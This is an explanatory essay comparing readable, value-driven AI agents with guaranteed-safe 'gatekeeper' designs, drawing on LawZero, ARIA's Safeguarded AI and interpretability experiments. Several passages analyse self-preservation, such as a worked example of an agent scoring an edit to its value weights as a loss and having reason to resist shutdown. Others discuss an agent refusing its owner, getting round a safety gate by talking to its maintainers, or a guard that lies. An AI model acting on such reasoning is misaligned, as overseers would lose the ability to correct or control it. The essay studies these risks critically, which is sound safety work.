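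A guard that learned from data could in principle acquire goals and lie. In a talk titled *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that his design may withhold knowledge but will not lie, so people can trust it when it expresses high confidence. (ELK, eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.) He concedes that this doesn't fully solve the problem. He also argues that predictors with goals are an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. This argument needs an extra premise, because training doesn't pick predictors at random. If having goals helped a predictor score well, training could produce one even though they are rare.

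LawZero, the non-profit organisation Bengio founded to build the system, has since published a formal safety case. It addresses one risk, that the predictor develops hidden goals, and LawZero presents it as an argument that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, unintended errors, or larger agents that developers build on top of the predictor, and LawZero's current research is moving towards such agents. Omitting unintended errors is serious if the predictor serves as a guard, because an agent that tries thousands of plans may come across one that the guard wrongly rates as safe, just as small changes to a photograph of the Alps made a classifier label it a dog.

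Bengio does not think technology is enough to prevent misuse. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could serve political ends "in the wrong hands", which is partly why LawZero has set up a board of prominent advisers.

LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports new government funding of 300 million Canadian dollars, which will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, still describes LawZero's Scientist AI as under construction. Bengio told CBS News that he wants companies to stop building ever more capable systems in the meantime, and such a pause would also give his own design time to catch up.

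### Safeguarded AI turns to cybersecurity

Safeguarded AI was to be the largest practical trial of the three-part design. David Dalrymple designed the £59 million programme for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

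AI companies then progressed faster than the programme, which had planned to fund a team to train specialised AI that could write models and proofs. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled this plan because he now expected commercial models to acquire many of the same skills anyway. The £18 million earmarked for it went into software tools for modelling and verification.

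ARIA later made a more fundamental change to the plan. It dropped the second phase of its work on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and moved its main effort on applications to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised programme thesis of May 2026, explains that the plan had assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this had proved false. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper who has taken over as programme director, adds in the thesis that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Dalrymple remains as an adviser.

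None of this refutes the three-part design, since the reasons concern timing and politics, but it postpones the test that would have revealed most about world models. In software, the program code is an exact description of much of what the verifier has to reason about, so the gap between model and reality is far smaller than in a hospital corridor. Software verification also has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military programme whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. The open problem was that the effort of proving scaled badly with the size of the system.

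In late 2026 ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, from code on Android phones to systems that contain AI agents. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further call with a cut-off at the end of October and awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

The first-phase physical projects are running to their scheduled end. In one of them, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before modelling those chains. Interviews also slowed the development of the old expert systems, though AI assistants may speed up the work this time. Ammann considers how much they can help an open question, because it depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. The programme ends in late 2027, and she has not yet decided whether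 to open another call for applications before then.

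## The two arguments step by step, and the objections that hit both

Zhu Songchun wants readable values inside an agent, while the guaranteed-safe design puts readable limits around one. Both depend on much the same chain of premises, although none of the authors sets it out in full:

1. The system stores its knowledge and goals in explicit form.
2. People can read that form.
3. What they read is what drives the system's behaviour.
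4. People can correct it, and the behaviour changes to match.
5. All this remains true when the system reaches general and then superhuman ability.

If all five are true, people can find a fault in a very capable system and repair it. They could still give it bad goals or misuse it, so the conclusion covers only one sense of "safer": that the system can be corrected.

Storing knowledge explicitly doesn't by itself make a system readable. Zhang Bo's group offers a reason to expect readability, pointing out that symbols are compositional. Simple symbols with known meanings combine into complex ones, as parts combine into a whole object, so anyone who understands the parts can follow the reasoning. This works for short chains of reasoning, but Watson's knowledge was also explicit, and its 200 million pages were too many for anyone to read.

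The premise about what drives behaviour is the easiest to overlook. A hospital robot could display "patient safety comes first" on a screen while a network trained on delivery times chose all its movements. Anyone could read the motto and an engineer could edit it, but neither would affect the patients. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-wrote, uses the example of a hungry monkey to describe how values ought to drive behaviour. Hunger gives the monkey the goal of getting bananas. Gravity rules out a two-metre jump, so the monkey climbs the tree. If an agent worked this way, someone who knew its values and some physics could predict actions like the climb. Engineers would have to test whether a particular agent chooses its actions this way.

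The authors don't all need the whole chain:

| Premise | Zhang Bo | Zhu Songchun | Marcus | Rudin | Guaranteed-safe authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit storage | Yes, for knowledge | Yes, for values and architecture | Yes, for rules and causal knowledge | No, a short calculation is enough | Yes, for the world model and specification |
| Readable | Yes | Yes | Partly, for debugging | Yes, for the whole model | Yes, except for the AI itself |
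| Drives behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the symbolic part | Yes, and the design ensures it | No, but every action must pass the gate |
| Correctable | Not for robustness, his main concern | Yes | Yes, for debugging | A person can overrule or replace the model | Yes, for the specification |
| Survives at high ability | General ability only | Yes | General ability only | No | Yes in 2024, but later defenders exclude many fields |

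Zhu's argument requires the most to be true and Rudin's the least, which is one reason Rudin's claim is easier to defend. The guaranteed-safe argument doesn't require a readable agent, but it does require a gate that the agent can't get round. Engineers can check this fairly easily for a robot whose motors take commands from a single controller, but it is much harder to check for an AI that can talk to the people who maintain the gate.

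### Values inside the agent, or limits around it

A household agent shouldn't obey a small child who wants sharp scissors to play with. Peng and colleagues use this example to argue that designers can't cover every such case with rules or training data, because any list is finite and daily life keeps producing situations that aren't on it. They therefore want an agent that generates its own tasks from its values and learns from exploration and human feedback. The abstract of Zhu's 2025 talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, describes the virtual child Tongtong as "driven by her own value system".

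An agent of this kind would refuse because the child's safety matters to it, and might find blunt scissors instead. A guaranteed-safe system would block the handover, whatever the agent's motives, if the world model predicted too high a risk of injury. Rudin wants tools that people can overrule, so in her approach a readable model might at most estimate the risk, and a parent would decide.

Zhu's version has an advantage when no parent is in the room and nobody has written a rule about scissors. But an agent that can refuse a child can also refuse an adult. It has to decide whose instructions to follow, and it could conclude that an owner who wants to switch it off is mistaken too.

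In addition to values, Peng and colleagues consider it essential to build systems, independent of the agent, that constrain the tasks it generates and the actions it takes. They want these systems to keep the agent in line with the values of society as a whole, rather than those of particular people or organisations. This is close to the guaranteed-safe gate, but doesn't require a proof. Another Chinese paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), recommends strictly limiting an agent's underlying values as well as giving it human ones.

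So the two lines of argument are closer than their slogans suggest, but their agreement weakens Zhu's case for a special architecture. An independent system that can stop an agent with readable values could stop an opaque agent in the same way. Good internal values would still help, because the agent would reach the external limits less often, but most of the assurance would come from those limits.

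### Whether built-in values make an agent easier to correct

BIGAI has built a small agent that makes the question concrete. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, present ValuePlanner, which lives in a simulated home and receives no task from outside. (The lead author is Zhang Chunhui, not Zhang Bo.) It has seven values, adapted from the ten in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory: bodily security, a secure environment, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship and enrichment. Each has a weight, and the agent tries to maximise:

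ΔV(τ) = Σ w · ΔV_t

Here τ is the whole sequence of states and actions, ΔV_t lists how much step t adds to each value, and w is the list of weights. For example, if tidying a room adds five units of stewardship and subtracts one unit of pleasure, an agent with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 scores it at 3.8. With the weights reversed, the score is 0.2.

Correction looks easy here, because an engineer can change the agent's character by editing seven weights. Without any retraining, the agent cleaned when the researchers gave it the weights of a "Steward" and chose leisure when they gave it those of a "Hedonist".

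The difficulty starts when an agent can predict the edit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent with weights of 0.8 on stewardship and 0.2 on pleasure expects to gain ten units of stewardship and two of pleasure next week. Its present weights value that at 8.4. If its owner swaps the weights, it will gain two units of stewardship and ten of pleasure, which its present weights value at only 3.6. An agent that judges the future by its present values therefore scores the edit as a loss of 4.8, and any action that prevents the edit as a gain. The same reasoning applies to almost any fixed values that an agent pursues over time, including good ones and opaque ones.

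ValuePlanner itself poses no such danger. It can act only through household actions that its designers defined, so it's hard to see how it could protect its own weights. It also can't add rules to its symbolic model, for instance by discovering that a bowl can serve as a lid. Its designers list this as a limitation and want future versions to overcome it. Being able to add rules would make the agent more useful, but it would also remove one of the things that keep it easy to correct.

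Zhu's group also gives agents survival needs, which are the lowest of the five levels in the value system in *The Tong Test*. Such an agent would have the same reason to resist a shutdown as Zeng and colleagues' machine. Designers could leave this value out, but an agent with any long-term goal would still have some reason to stay on, because it can't pursue the goal once it is shut down.

Stuart Russell offers a possible answer in *If We Succeed* (2022). He objects to what he calls AI's standard model, in which designers give a machine a fixed, known objective, and proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective. Suppose a household robot assigns a 60% probability to its owner wanting a certain plan and 40% to the owner not wanting it. The plan is worth 10 if the owner wants it and −10 if not. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits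 and lets the owner stop a bad plan, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does better by letting the owner stop it.

A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting for its owner's approval. If acting is worth 10 and the owner wrongly stops one good plan in ten, waiting is worth only 9. ValuePlanner's agent is in the same position, because its weights are fixed and it treats them as the final measure of success. It therefore fits Russell's standard model, even though its values are easy to read.

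Dalrymple and colleagues describe a version of the uncertainty argument as a game in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine has to learn the goal from the person's behaviour, which requires an assumption about how behaviour reveals preferences. If that assumption is wrong, the machine may become confident about the wrong goal and stop deferring to the person.

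Built-in values are thus easy to edit while the agent cannot influence the edit. They become harder to correct as the agent gets better at predicting changes and acting on those predictions, and a general agent would be good at both. A specification outside the agent has an advantage because an engineer can change it without changing what the agent wants. This advantage lasts only while the agent has no access to the specification, which it may still have a reason to weaken.

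### The medicine robot that obeys every rule

Symbol grounding is a problem for both designs. Suppose a hospital robot hands out one medicine and follows a perfect dosing rule that gives adults 400 milligrams and children 100 (the doses are invented). Doctors wrote the rule, everyone can read it, and a verifier has proved that the robot always follows it. The robot uses a camera and a neural network to classify each patient as an adult or a child, and the network mislabels 2% of patients.

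In 1,000 decisions, the robot applies the wrong branch of the rule about 20 times, but the log records that it obeyed the rule every time. A typical entry reads "child, child's dose, rule satisfied", and it looks the same whether the patient was a child or an adult.

Suppose that 900 of the patients are adults and 100 are children, and that the robot mislabels 2% of each group. Then 18 adults get a quarter of their dose, and two children get four times theirs. The robot labels 116 patients as children, and 18 of them are adults, so the label "child" is wrong about 16% of the time, well above the 2% error rate.

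A readable rule can even lead to a harmful correction. Suppose nurses report that several patients on the child's dose are getting too little medicine. An engineer reads the log, sees no broken rule, and doubles the child's dose. The 18 adults are slightly better off, but 98 real children get twice the right amount. The engineer could read the rule, the rule drove the behaviour, and the edit took effect. The edit caused harm because "child" in the log meant "patient whom the network labelled a child".

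A formal proof has the same gap, because it covers the labels and not the patients they describe. Researchers have also measured reasoning shortcuts, in which a neurosymbolic system gives correct answers and obeys its rules even though the concepts it learned don't have their intended meanings.

The explicit design does have an advantage once someone knows about the errors. A nurse can compare 20 wrong doses with the patients' ages and find that the rule was right and the label wrong every time. The engineers then know which component to repair. The cause would be harder to find in an end-to-end robot that made the same mistakes. But someone has to look at the patients to discover the errors, and a clean log gives people less reason to look.

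Engineers can also ground the symbol in something more reliable, and the best source here is probably the patient's age in the hospital's records, much as Bosch's robot takes the size of a hole from the design files. Another option is redundancy. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two parts each fail independently at a rate of 1/n, both fail at a rate of 1/n². A second classifier with a 2% error rate would make the same mistake as the first in 0.04% of cases, or one patient in 2,500. The two would disagree in about 39 cases in 1,000, which the robot could pass to a nurse. This works only if the errors are independent, and two networks that look at the same patient in the same poor light may well make the same mistake.

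Ages are easy because hospitals record them, but there is no such record for "distress", "consent" or "harm", which a general agent's values would need as symbols. For most of the concepts that matter in Zhu's agents, and many that would appear in a broad safety specification, nobody has anything as good as hospital records.

### Values that nobody wrote down

Even a perfectly grounded system can have the wrong list of values. ValuePlanner leaves out three of Schwartz's ten values: power, tradition and universalism, which covers care for people in general. It also merges benevolence and conformity into "stewardship", which concerns looking after the home. The reason given is that nobody else lives in the simulated home, which is sensible for the experiment. But if the same agent worked in a family's kitchen, none of its seven weights would clearly represent the welfare of the people there.

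This example also supports the case for explicit values. Anyone who reads the seven names can quickly see that care for other people is missing, while a similar omission in a network's weights might stay hidden until it caused harm. But readers can only notice a missing value if they think of it, and the most dangerous omissions may be ones that nobody thinks of.

How a system combines its values also matters. If a cleaning robot loses 100 points for an injury and gains one for each object it tidies, 101 tidy objects outweigh an injury. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a ranked rulebook for self-driving cars, so that no amount of comfort could compensate for breaking a safety rule. Taken literally, this ranking would stop the car from ever moving, because every journey carries some risk. People therefore have to choose an acceptable level of risk, and they will disagree about it.

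Guaranteed-safe designs handle one part of this problem better than ValuePlanner. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely. Once the predicted risk is below the limit, the AI gains nothing under the specification by lowering it further. ValuePlanner's total has no upper limit, so an agent can always gain more. ValuePlanner does give less credit for repeating similar actions, which discourages an agent from cleaning the same table all day but doesn't cap the total.

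Designers could instead let a machine learn values from people. Peng and colleagues allow this, saying that an agent's values may be "explicit, implicit, or mixed". Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data can't uniquely identify a person's goals, even in unlimited amounts. Someone who tidies the living room every evening may love order, expect visitors or want to avoid an argument. If that person falls ill, the right way for a machine to help depends on which motive they had. Learned models of values are also usually unreadable, so this solution gives up the readability that made the design attractive.

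In his 2025 abstract, Zhu goes further and says that morality and social norms "emerge from the CUV framework as a solution to AGI safety". If morality emerges, nobody has written it down, so people would have to check what emerged. That may be possible, but this argument differs from the one he gave Russell, which depended on people representing the agent explicitly.

Defenders of explicit values can fairly reply that every approach has this problem. A company that trains a language model on human ratings also has to decide what counts as a good answer. Dalrymple and colleagues say AI could help by finding cases where two draft specifications disagree, for people to settle. That would catch many mistakes, but not the ones both drafts share. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer end-to-end systems, but it counts against any claim that explicit values solve the problem of goals.

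### A million readable rules

If a person needs one minute to check a rule, a million rules take about eight working years, which a team could manage. But rules also interact. In the loan example, each rule looked reasonable, and the fault appeared only when an applicant opened a 23rd account and moved from one rule to the other. A million rules form about 500 billion pairs, and checking them at one second per pair would take nearly 16,000 years without a break. Some faults also involve three or more rules.

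Modular design can greatly reduce the work. If each rule interacts with only 20 others, ten people could check the resulting ten million pairs in about two months. Chiatti and colleagues point out that causal models are naturally modular, so people can change one part of a causal graph without changing the rest. Software can also search for contradictions faster than any person, although it can't determine whether a consistent set of rules is a good one.

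It's unclear whether general knowledge can be this modular. A wet floor is relevant to walking, electricity, a sleeping dog and whether someone left a tap on. Common sense is useful largely because it connects things that an engineer would put in separate files. Chiatti and colleagues see a related problem in language models that call tools, which become less reliable at choosing tools and combining their results as the tools grow in number and variety.

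A person can understand a single decision by a huge system without reading all its rules. To find out why the system refused a loan, a clerk needs only the rules that applied to that applicant. But this kind of local explanation comes after a decision, and someone who wants to know in advance what an agent will never do has to consider all the rules that might apply.

The objection is strongest against Zhu's proposal, because a general agent would need general knowledge. A guaranteed-safe system can limit its world model to a power grid or a warehouse, which can keep the model small enough to audit. It loses this advantage if the world model has to cover all the ways an AI could harm people, as in the original proposal.

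### Harmful plans made of harmless steps

People could understand every rule in a system and still fail to predict what it will do. The chess program Deep Blue is an example from the symbolic tradition. According to Zhang Bo's group, its engineers worked with chess masters to adjust 6,000 parameters in the function that rates positions, and the machine could examine 200 million moves a second. Knowing the rules of chess didn't tell its opponents which move it would make.

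In chess, the worst a surprising move can do is lose the game. A household agent with 20 possible actions at each step has about ten trillion possible ten-step plans, and some will be dangerous even though sensible rules allow every step. For example, the agent could burn the house down by switching off a smoke alarm to clean it, heating oil for dinner, and leaving the kitchen to answer the door.

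ValuePlanner shows what a symbolic planner can and can't rule out. Its language model proposes a goal, and a standard planning program looks for actions that reach it. If the planner finds no plan, ValuePlanner's designers treat that as proof that the goal is unreachable from the current state. If it finds one, that shows only that the plan is possible according to the planner's model. The planner can check whether the plan is harmful only if someone has described the harm.

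Search also makes mistakes in the model more dangerous. Suppose an agent compares 10,000 plans, and ten of them look better than they are because the model leaves something out. If the agent picked at random, it would choose one of these ten once in 1,000 times. But it picks the plan with the highest predicted score, and the omission has raised the scores of these ten, so it might choose one of them almost every time. Better search would make this worse unless the model improved too.

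The explicit approach answers part of this well. A symbolic plan is listed in full before the first action, so a person or a program can examine all of it. Designers can also forbid outcomes, such as a hot stove in an empty kitchen with the alarm off, instead of steps. Guaranteed-safe AI uses this method, which would catch the kitchen plan if the world model covered fire. An end-to-end agent may also write out a plan, but its design doesn't ensure that it follows the plan.

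This is one of the best arguments for readable plans when agents have roughly human abilities and work in a well-modelled setting. It is weaker for superhuman agents, because their plans may be too long or strange for people to judge, and the search will be better at finding gaps in the model than people are at closing them.

### Learned parts in a readable frame

Most of the proposals use neural networks somewhere, so the important question is which decisions the networks make. In ValuePlanner, people choose the seven weights and can read them, and they can also read the actions that a symbolic planner produces from goals. Between these two steps, a language model decides which goals would best serve the weights. The language model also acts as a critic and reviews the proposed goals, but such a critic is no more readable than the generator it reviews.

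So the opaque part, the language model, proposes the goals, which is the step that matters most for safety. Given the same high weight on "environmental security", it could propose locking a window or locking the front door with a visitor inside, and the planner would carry out either goal.

The experiments give some idea of how well the weights control the behaviour. The researchers compared ValuePlanner in ten scenarios with four other ways of using language models, which all received the same descriptions of the values. A language model scored the results. ValuePlanner's value gain was 17.1, against 11.9 for the best alternative, and it used a wider range of actions.

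They also tested whether an observer could infer an agent's values from its behaviour, with a score of 1 meaning that the inferred ranking matched the true one perfectly. ValuePlanner scored 0.80, and ReAct, a much simpler method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, scored 0.81. The scores varied too much between runs for this difference to be meaningful, so the test provides no evidence that the more elaborate architecture ties behaviour more closely to the stated values. In a separate study, people who watched 16 of ValuePlanner's runs guessed its priorities better than chance. The weights clearly influence its behaviour, but values described to a language model in words may do so too.

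Guaranteed-safe designs also reintroduce learned parts, in world models trained on data and in specifications whose terms depend on neural networks. A verifier limits the damage a learned part can do when that part only proposes actions. It gives less protection when the learned part supplies the facts the verifier uses, as the medicine robot's classifier did.

A sensible response is to give learned parts jobs in which something else can check their output, as Lean checks AlphaProof's proofs. ValuePlanner combines a neural judge of values with a symbolic planner, and nothing comparable to Lean can check whether locking the front door was a good way to promote security. This division of labour suits the present strengths of the two technologies, but it is a poor one for safety.

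### "The Bitter Lesson"

A design makes the world safer only if people use it, so its competitiveness matters for safety. If Sutton is right that general methods with more computing power keep outperforming the alternatives, companies and governments would choose those methods over a readable system. The readable system might then protect almost nobody, even if it were safer.

Some good evidence for Sutton comes from Zhang Bo's own group. Zhang and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, taught itself by playing on the order of 100 million games. People have played only about 30 million serious games in 1,000 years. The group stresses that such systems needed no help from experts in the field. Before 2015, the best Go programs had reached only the level of a good amateur. The group also says that symbolic AI can use few mathematical tools apart from logic,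 which makes it hard to run efficiently on computers. The progress of large models since 2020 has strengthened Sutton's case.

Advocates of explicit knowledge have several replies, one of which is that it reduces the data a system needs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of inductive logic programming, in which a system searches for logical rules that fit positive examples and exclude negative ones. Background knowledge rules out most candidate rules in advance, so the system can learn from a few cases. This helps more in medicine or engineering, where data may be scarce, than in fields where companies can collect or generate as much data as they need.

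Chiatti and colleagues reply that some of the most successful systems are already hybrids, and they credit the Alpha systems' performance to the close combination of neural networks with symbolic search. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks symbols are obsolete, but a weaker one to Sutton, who counts search among the general methods that benefit from more computing power. The symbols in these systems are mostly the rules of a game or of logic, which are exact and easy to write. The systems' success doesn't show that a large store of common sense or values would be worth the effort of building.

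Zhu's argument is strategic. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises an interview with him, reports his view that China should explore several routes at once, including models of human cognition and "small data", instead of following the American focus on data and computing power. If a country can't be sure which route will work, it is reasonable to fund research on several, including Zhu's, but that gives no reason to expect his to win.

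Companies don't seem to be waiting for a principled hybrid either. Chiatti and colleagues, who want one, acknowledge that companies release products without formal neurosymbolic methods. Such a company will adopt a more readable architecture only if it offers something that improvised code around a neural network doesn't, such as a guarantee that customers or regulators demand.

The objection has less force against Rudin, whose models compete in fields where short rules can perform as well as opaque models. Guaranteed-safe AI also avoids part of it, because the agent behind the gate can be the most capable large model available. The gate still makes the system less competitive, because it requires modelling and proof, and a cautious limit forbids some useful actions. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers above a certain level of risk to have to show that their systems are safe. A law requiring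 this would make unverified systems less competitive, however capable they are. Zhu's approach would benefit from such a law only if regulators accepted readable values as evidence of safety, and they would first need measurements that connect those values to what the agent does.

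## Controlled experiments: do readable designs give people more control?

Published experiments on readable designs use much smaller systems than the general agents Zhu Songchun has in mind. The tasks involve apartment prices, medicine bottles, a computer game and sums of handwritten digits. One advantage of small tasks is that researchers usually know the right answer and can change one thing at a time.

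### What readability costs in accuracy

If readable models were much less accurate, people would have to give up one kind of safety to get another. Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests were about as accurate as COMPAS, but this is a weak test of readable against opaque designs, because COMPAS may itself be a simple formula. IBM's two loan rules are a fairer test, and they came close to the accuracy of the best model of any kind.

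Images are harder, because nobody can write useful rules about single pixels. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) tested a neurosymbolic model on real driving scenes. A neural network scores each scene on 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and a layer of logic uses those scores to determine whether the car should move forward, stop or turn. The researchers report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model misses real cases or reports false ones.

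The model scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts when trained only on the correct actions. Adding correct concepts to the training raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Another version, which learned the concepts first and then kept them fixed, scored 60.3 on concepts and only 64.8 on actions.

Bringing the concepts closer to their names lowered accuracy by three to seven points. The comparison includes no fully opaque network, so it doesn't show how the rules themselves affect accuracy. The practical danger is that a company that checked only the car's actions would choose the version with the worse concepts. Marconato and colleagues note that researchers in this field commonly tune their models for the final answer.

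A robot from Zhu Songchun's circle did better with a readable part than without it. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, built a robot that opens medicine bottles, some with safety caps. It learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors, and it has two main parts:

- A symbolic planner uses a learned grammar of actions, which describes the sequences of steps (grasp, push, twist, pull and so on) that tend to open a bottle.
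- A neural network works from touch. It translates the forces on the gripper into what a human hand would feel, and predicts what a person would do next.

The robot tried each of five bottles 31 times with the planner alone, with the touch network alone and with both. The combination succeeded significantly more often than either part, and the two parts did not differ significantly. On the two bottles that were new to the robot, the planner did about as well as on similar familiar bottles, while the touch network did significantly worse. The planner's weakness was complicated locks, such as a cap that opens only when the robot pinches it at particular points.

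This is modest evidence that explicit structure helps with unfamiliar inputs, at least when a learned part supplies the sense of touch. But nobody tried to fool the robot's sensors, so the experiment doesn't show whether a design like Zhang Bo's dual-space model would resist an attack like the one on the photograph of the Alps.

### An apartment with three bathrooms

People can correct a model only if they notice that it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people notice its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people from an online labour market estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

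Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only the apartment's features and the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight. On ordinary apartments the two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

The two-feature formula starts with a fixed figure and adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It therefore values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. Few buyers would pay that much more for two spare bathrooms, and anyone who reads the formula can work out that it will overvalue this apartment. The researchers put this apartment at the end of the test.

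In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, which agrees with the result of the FICO contest. But they followed the model no more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw none. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model, but those who saw a formula made larger errors about the actual price. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results.

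Why would a formula make people worse at this? Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted them from the odd apartment. Guessing the model's price first may also have fixed a high figure in their minds. The later experiments support this explanation:

- In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they learned anything about the model. The disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared.
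- In the fourth, some of the 800 participants got a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected less. With it, people corrected more, and the formula made no significant difference.

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway. On average, people moved about as far whether the advice came from the simple visible formula, the eight-feature black box, or the same black box described as a human expert.

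These results count against the idea that people who can see a model's workings will notice its mistakes while using it. The best evidence that readability can still help comes from the researchers, who could see how much weight the formula gave to bathrooms and so knew before the experiment which apartments it would get wrong. They had time and a reason to look for faults, while the participants had twelve prices to estimate and were paid the same whatever they answered. I think this supports auditing a readable system before release more than it supports relying on a supervisor who watches it work.

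The study was limited to laypeople using one kind of model for one kind of decision. A loan officer who answers for bad loans might examine a model more carefully. The researchers also warn that the choice of features may have affected the results, since participants could see six facts about each apartment that the simple model did not use.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports a similar result for post hoc explanations. People used the explanations to judge which opaque model was more accurate, and the number of features in an explanation had no detectable effect on their success (estimated effect 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). Short explanations may still help people predict a model's output, but that is a different skill from judging which model is more accurate.

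### Trust in the bottle-opening robot

The *Science of Safe AI* workshop distinguished safety from perceived safety and noted that people may see a safe system as unsafe. Seeing an unsafe system as safe is usually more dangerous. Trust in a robot is justified only if it rises and falls with what the robot can do.

Edmonds and colleagues showed their bottle-opening robot to 150 people in five groups. Everyone watched one video in which it opened a bottle and one in which it failed. One group saw only the videos. The other four groups each also saw either the planner's steps as they happened, a live display of the forces on the gripper, both, or a written summary at the end. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Afterwards they watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted the robot's next action from eight options,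 so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| What people saw besides the video | Trust, compared with video alone | Prediction, compared with video alone |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's steps | Higher (p = 0.027) | Better (p = 0.004) |
| Forces on the gripper | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both | Higher (p = 0.019) | Better (p = 0.002) |
| Written summary | No significant difference | Better (p = 0.036) |

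The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect. Five groups allow ten comparisons between pairs, so chance alone could easily produce a low p-value in one of them. A strict correction would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The two strongest prediction results pass it, but none of the trust results do. The evidence is therefore stronger that live symbolic explanations make the robot more predictable than that they increase trust, and predictability matters more for safety.

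All five groups watched the same robot, so the higher trust ratings can't reflect a more capable machine. They might have been more accurate, if people who saw only the video underestimated the robot. We can't tell, because the analysis compares the groups with each other and not with the robot's success rate. Edmonds and colleagues also treat correct prediction as a measure of trust. I would keep the two separate, because someone who can predict exactly how a robot will fail has good reason not to trust it.

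Edmonds and colleagues' most useful result for designers is that the part of a system that contributes most to performance may not be the part that makes people trust it. The touch network contributed more than the planner on the hardest bottle, but showing people its signals did little for their trust. Showing them the planner's steps increased trust, even where touch contributed much of the performance. A company that wanted confident customers could therefore display the planner prominently and leave the network's faults unfixed. They recommend combining parts that increase trust with parts that perform well, which is reasonable as long as someone also checks that the trust is deserved.

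### Teaching three scouts what matters

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) is a more direct test of control than the bottle study, in which people could only watch, because it let people influence the robots. Zhu Songchun co-wrote both studies.

The participants played a computer game as commanders who sent three robot scouts across an unknown map with bombs on it. The scouts had four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. The researchers gave each commander a set of percentages for how much each goal mattered, and the scouts had to work these out. In each round, every scout proposed a route and the commander accepted or rejected it. The scouts then updated their estimate of the commander's values and acted on it.

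The scouts learned from each answer in two ways. A commander who accepts a fast route that skips some gold probably values time, so the scouts raised their estimate of how much time mattered to the commander. They also assumed that the commander was trying to teach them, so they considered why this answer would be more helpful than the other seven possible answers in a round of three proposals.

Yuan and colleagues assigned 45 people to each of three groups. One group saw only the proposals. A second also saw a sentence about each route's main benefit. The third saw what each scout would gain and give up, along with its current estimate of the commander's values. The scouts used the same decision method in all three groups.

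The researchers compared the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true one using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Four goals make six pairs, so τ is 4/6, or about 0.67, if five pairs are in the right order and one is not. Perfect agreement gives 1, and unrelated rankings average about 0. The scouts scored about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.5 means about 75% of the pairs are in the right order, compared with 60% at 0.2. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

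Full explanations did help people understand the scouts. From halfway through the game, people who received them judged the scouts' current values better than either of the other groups did. Those who saw only proposals did not improve during the game, which suggests that watching an agent may not be enough to learn its values.

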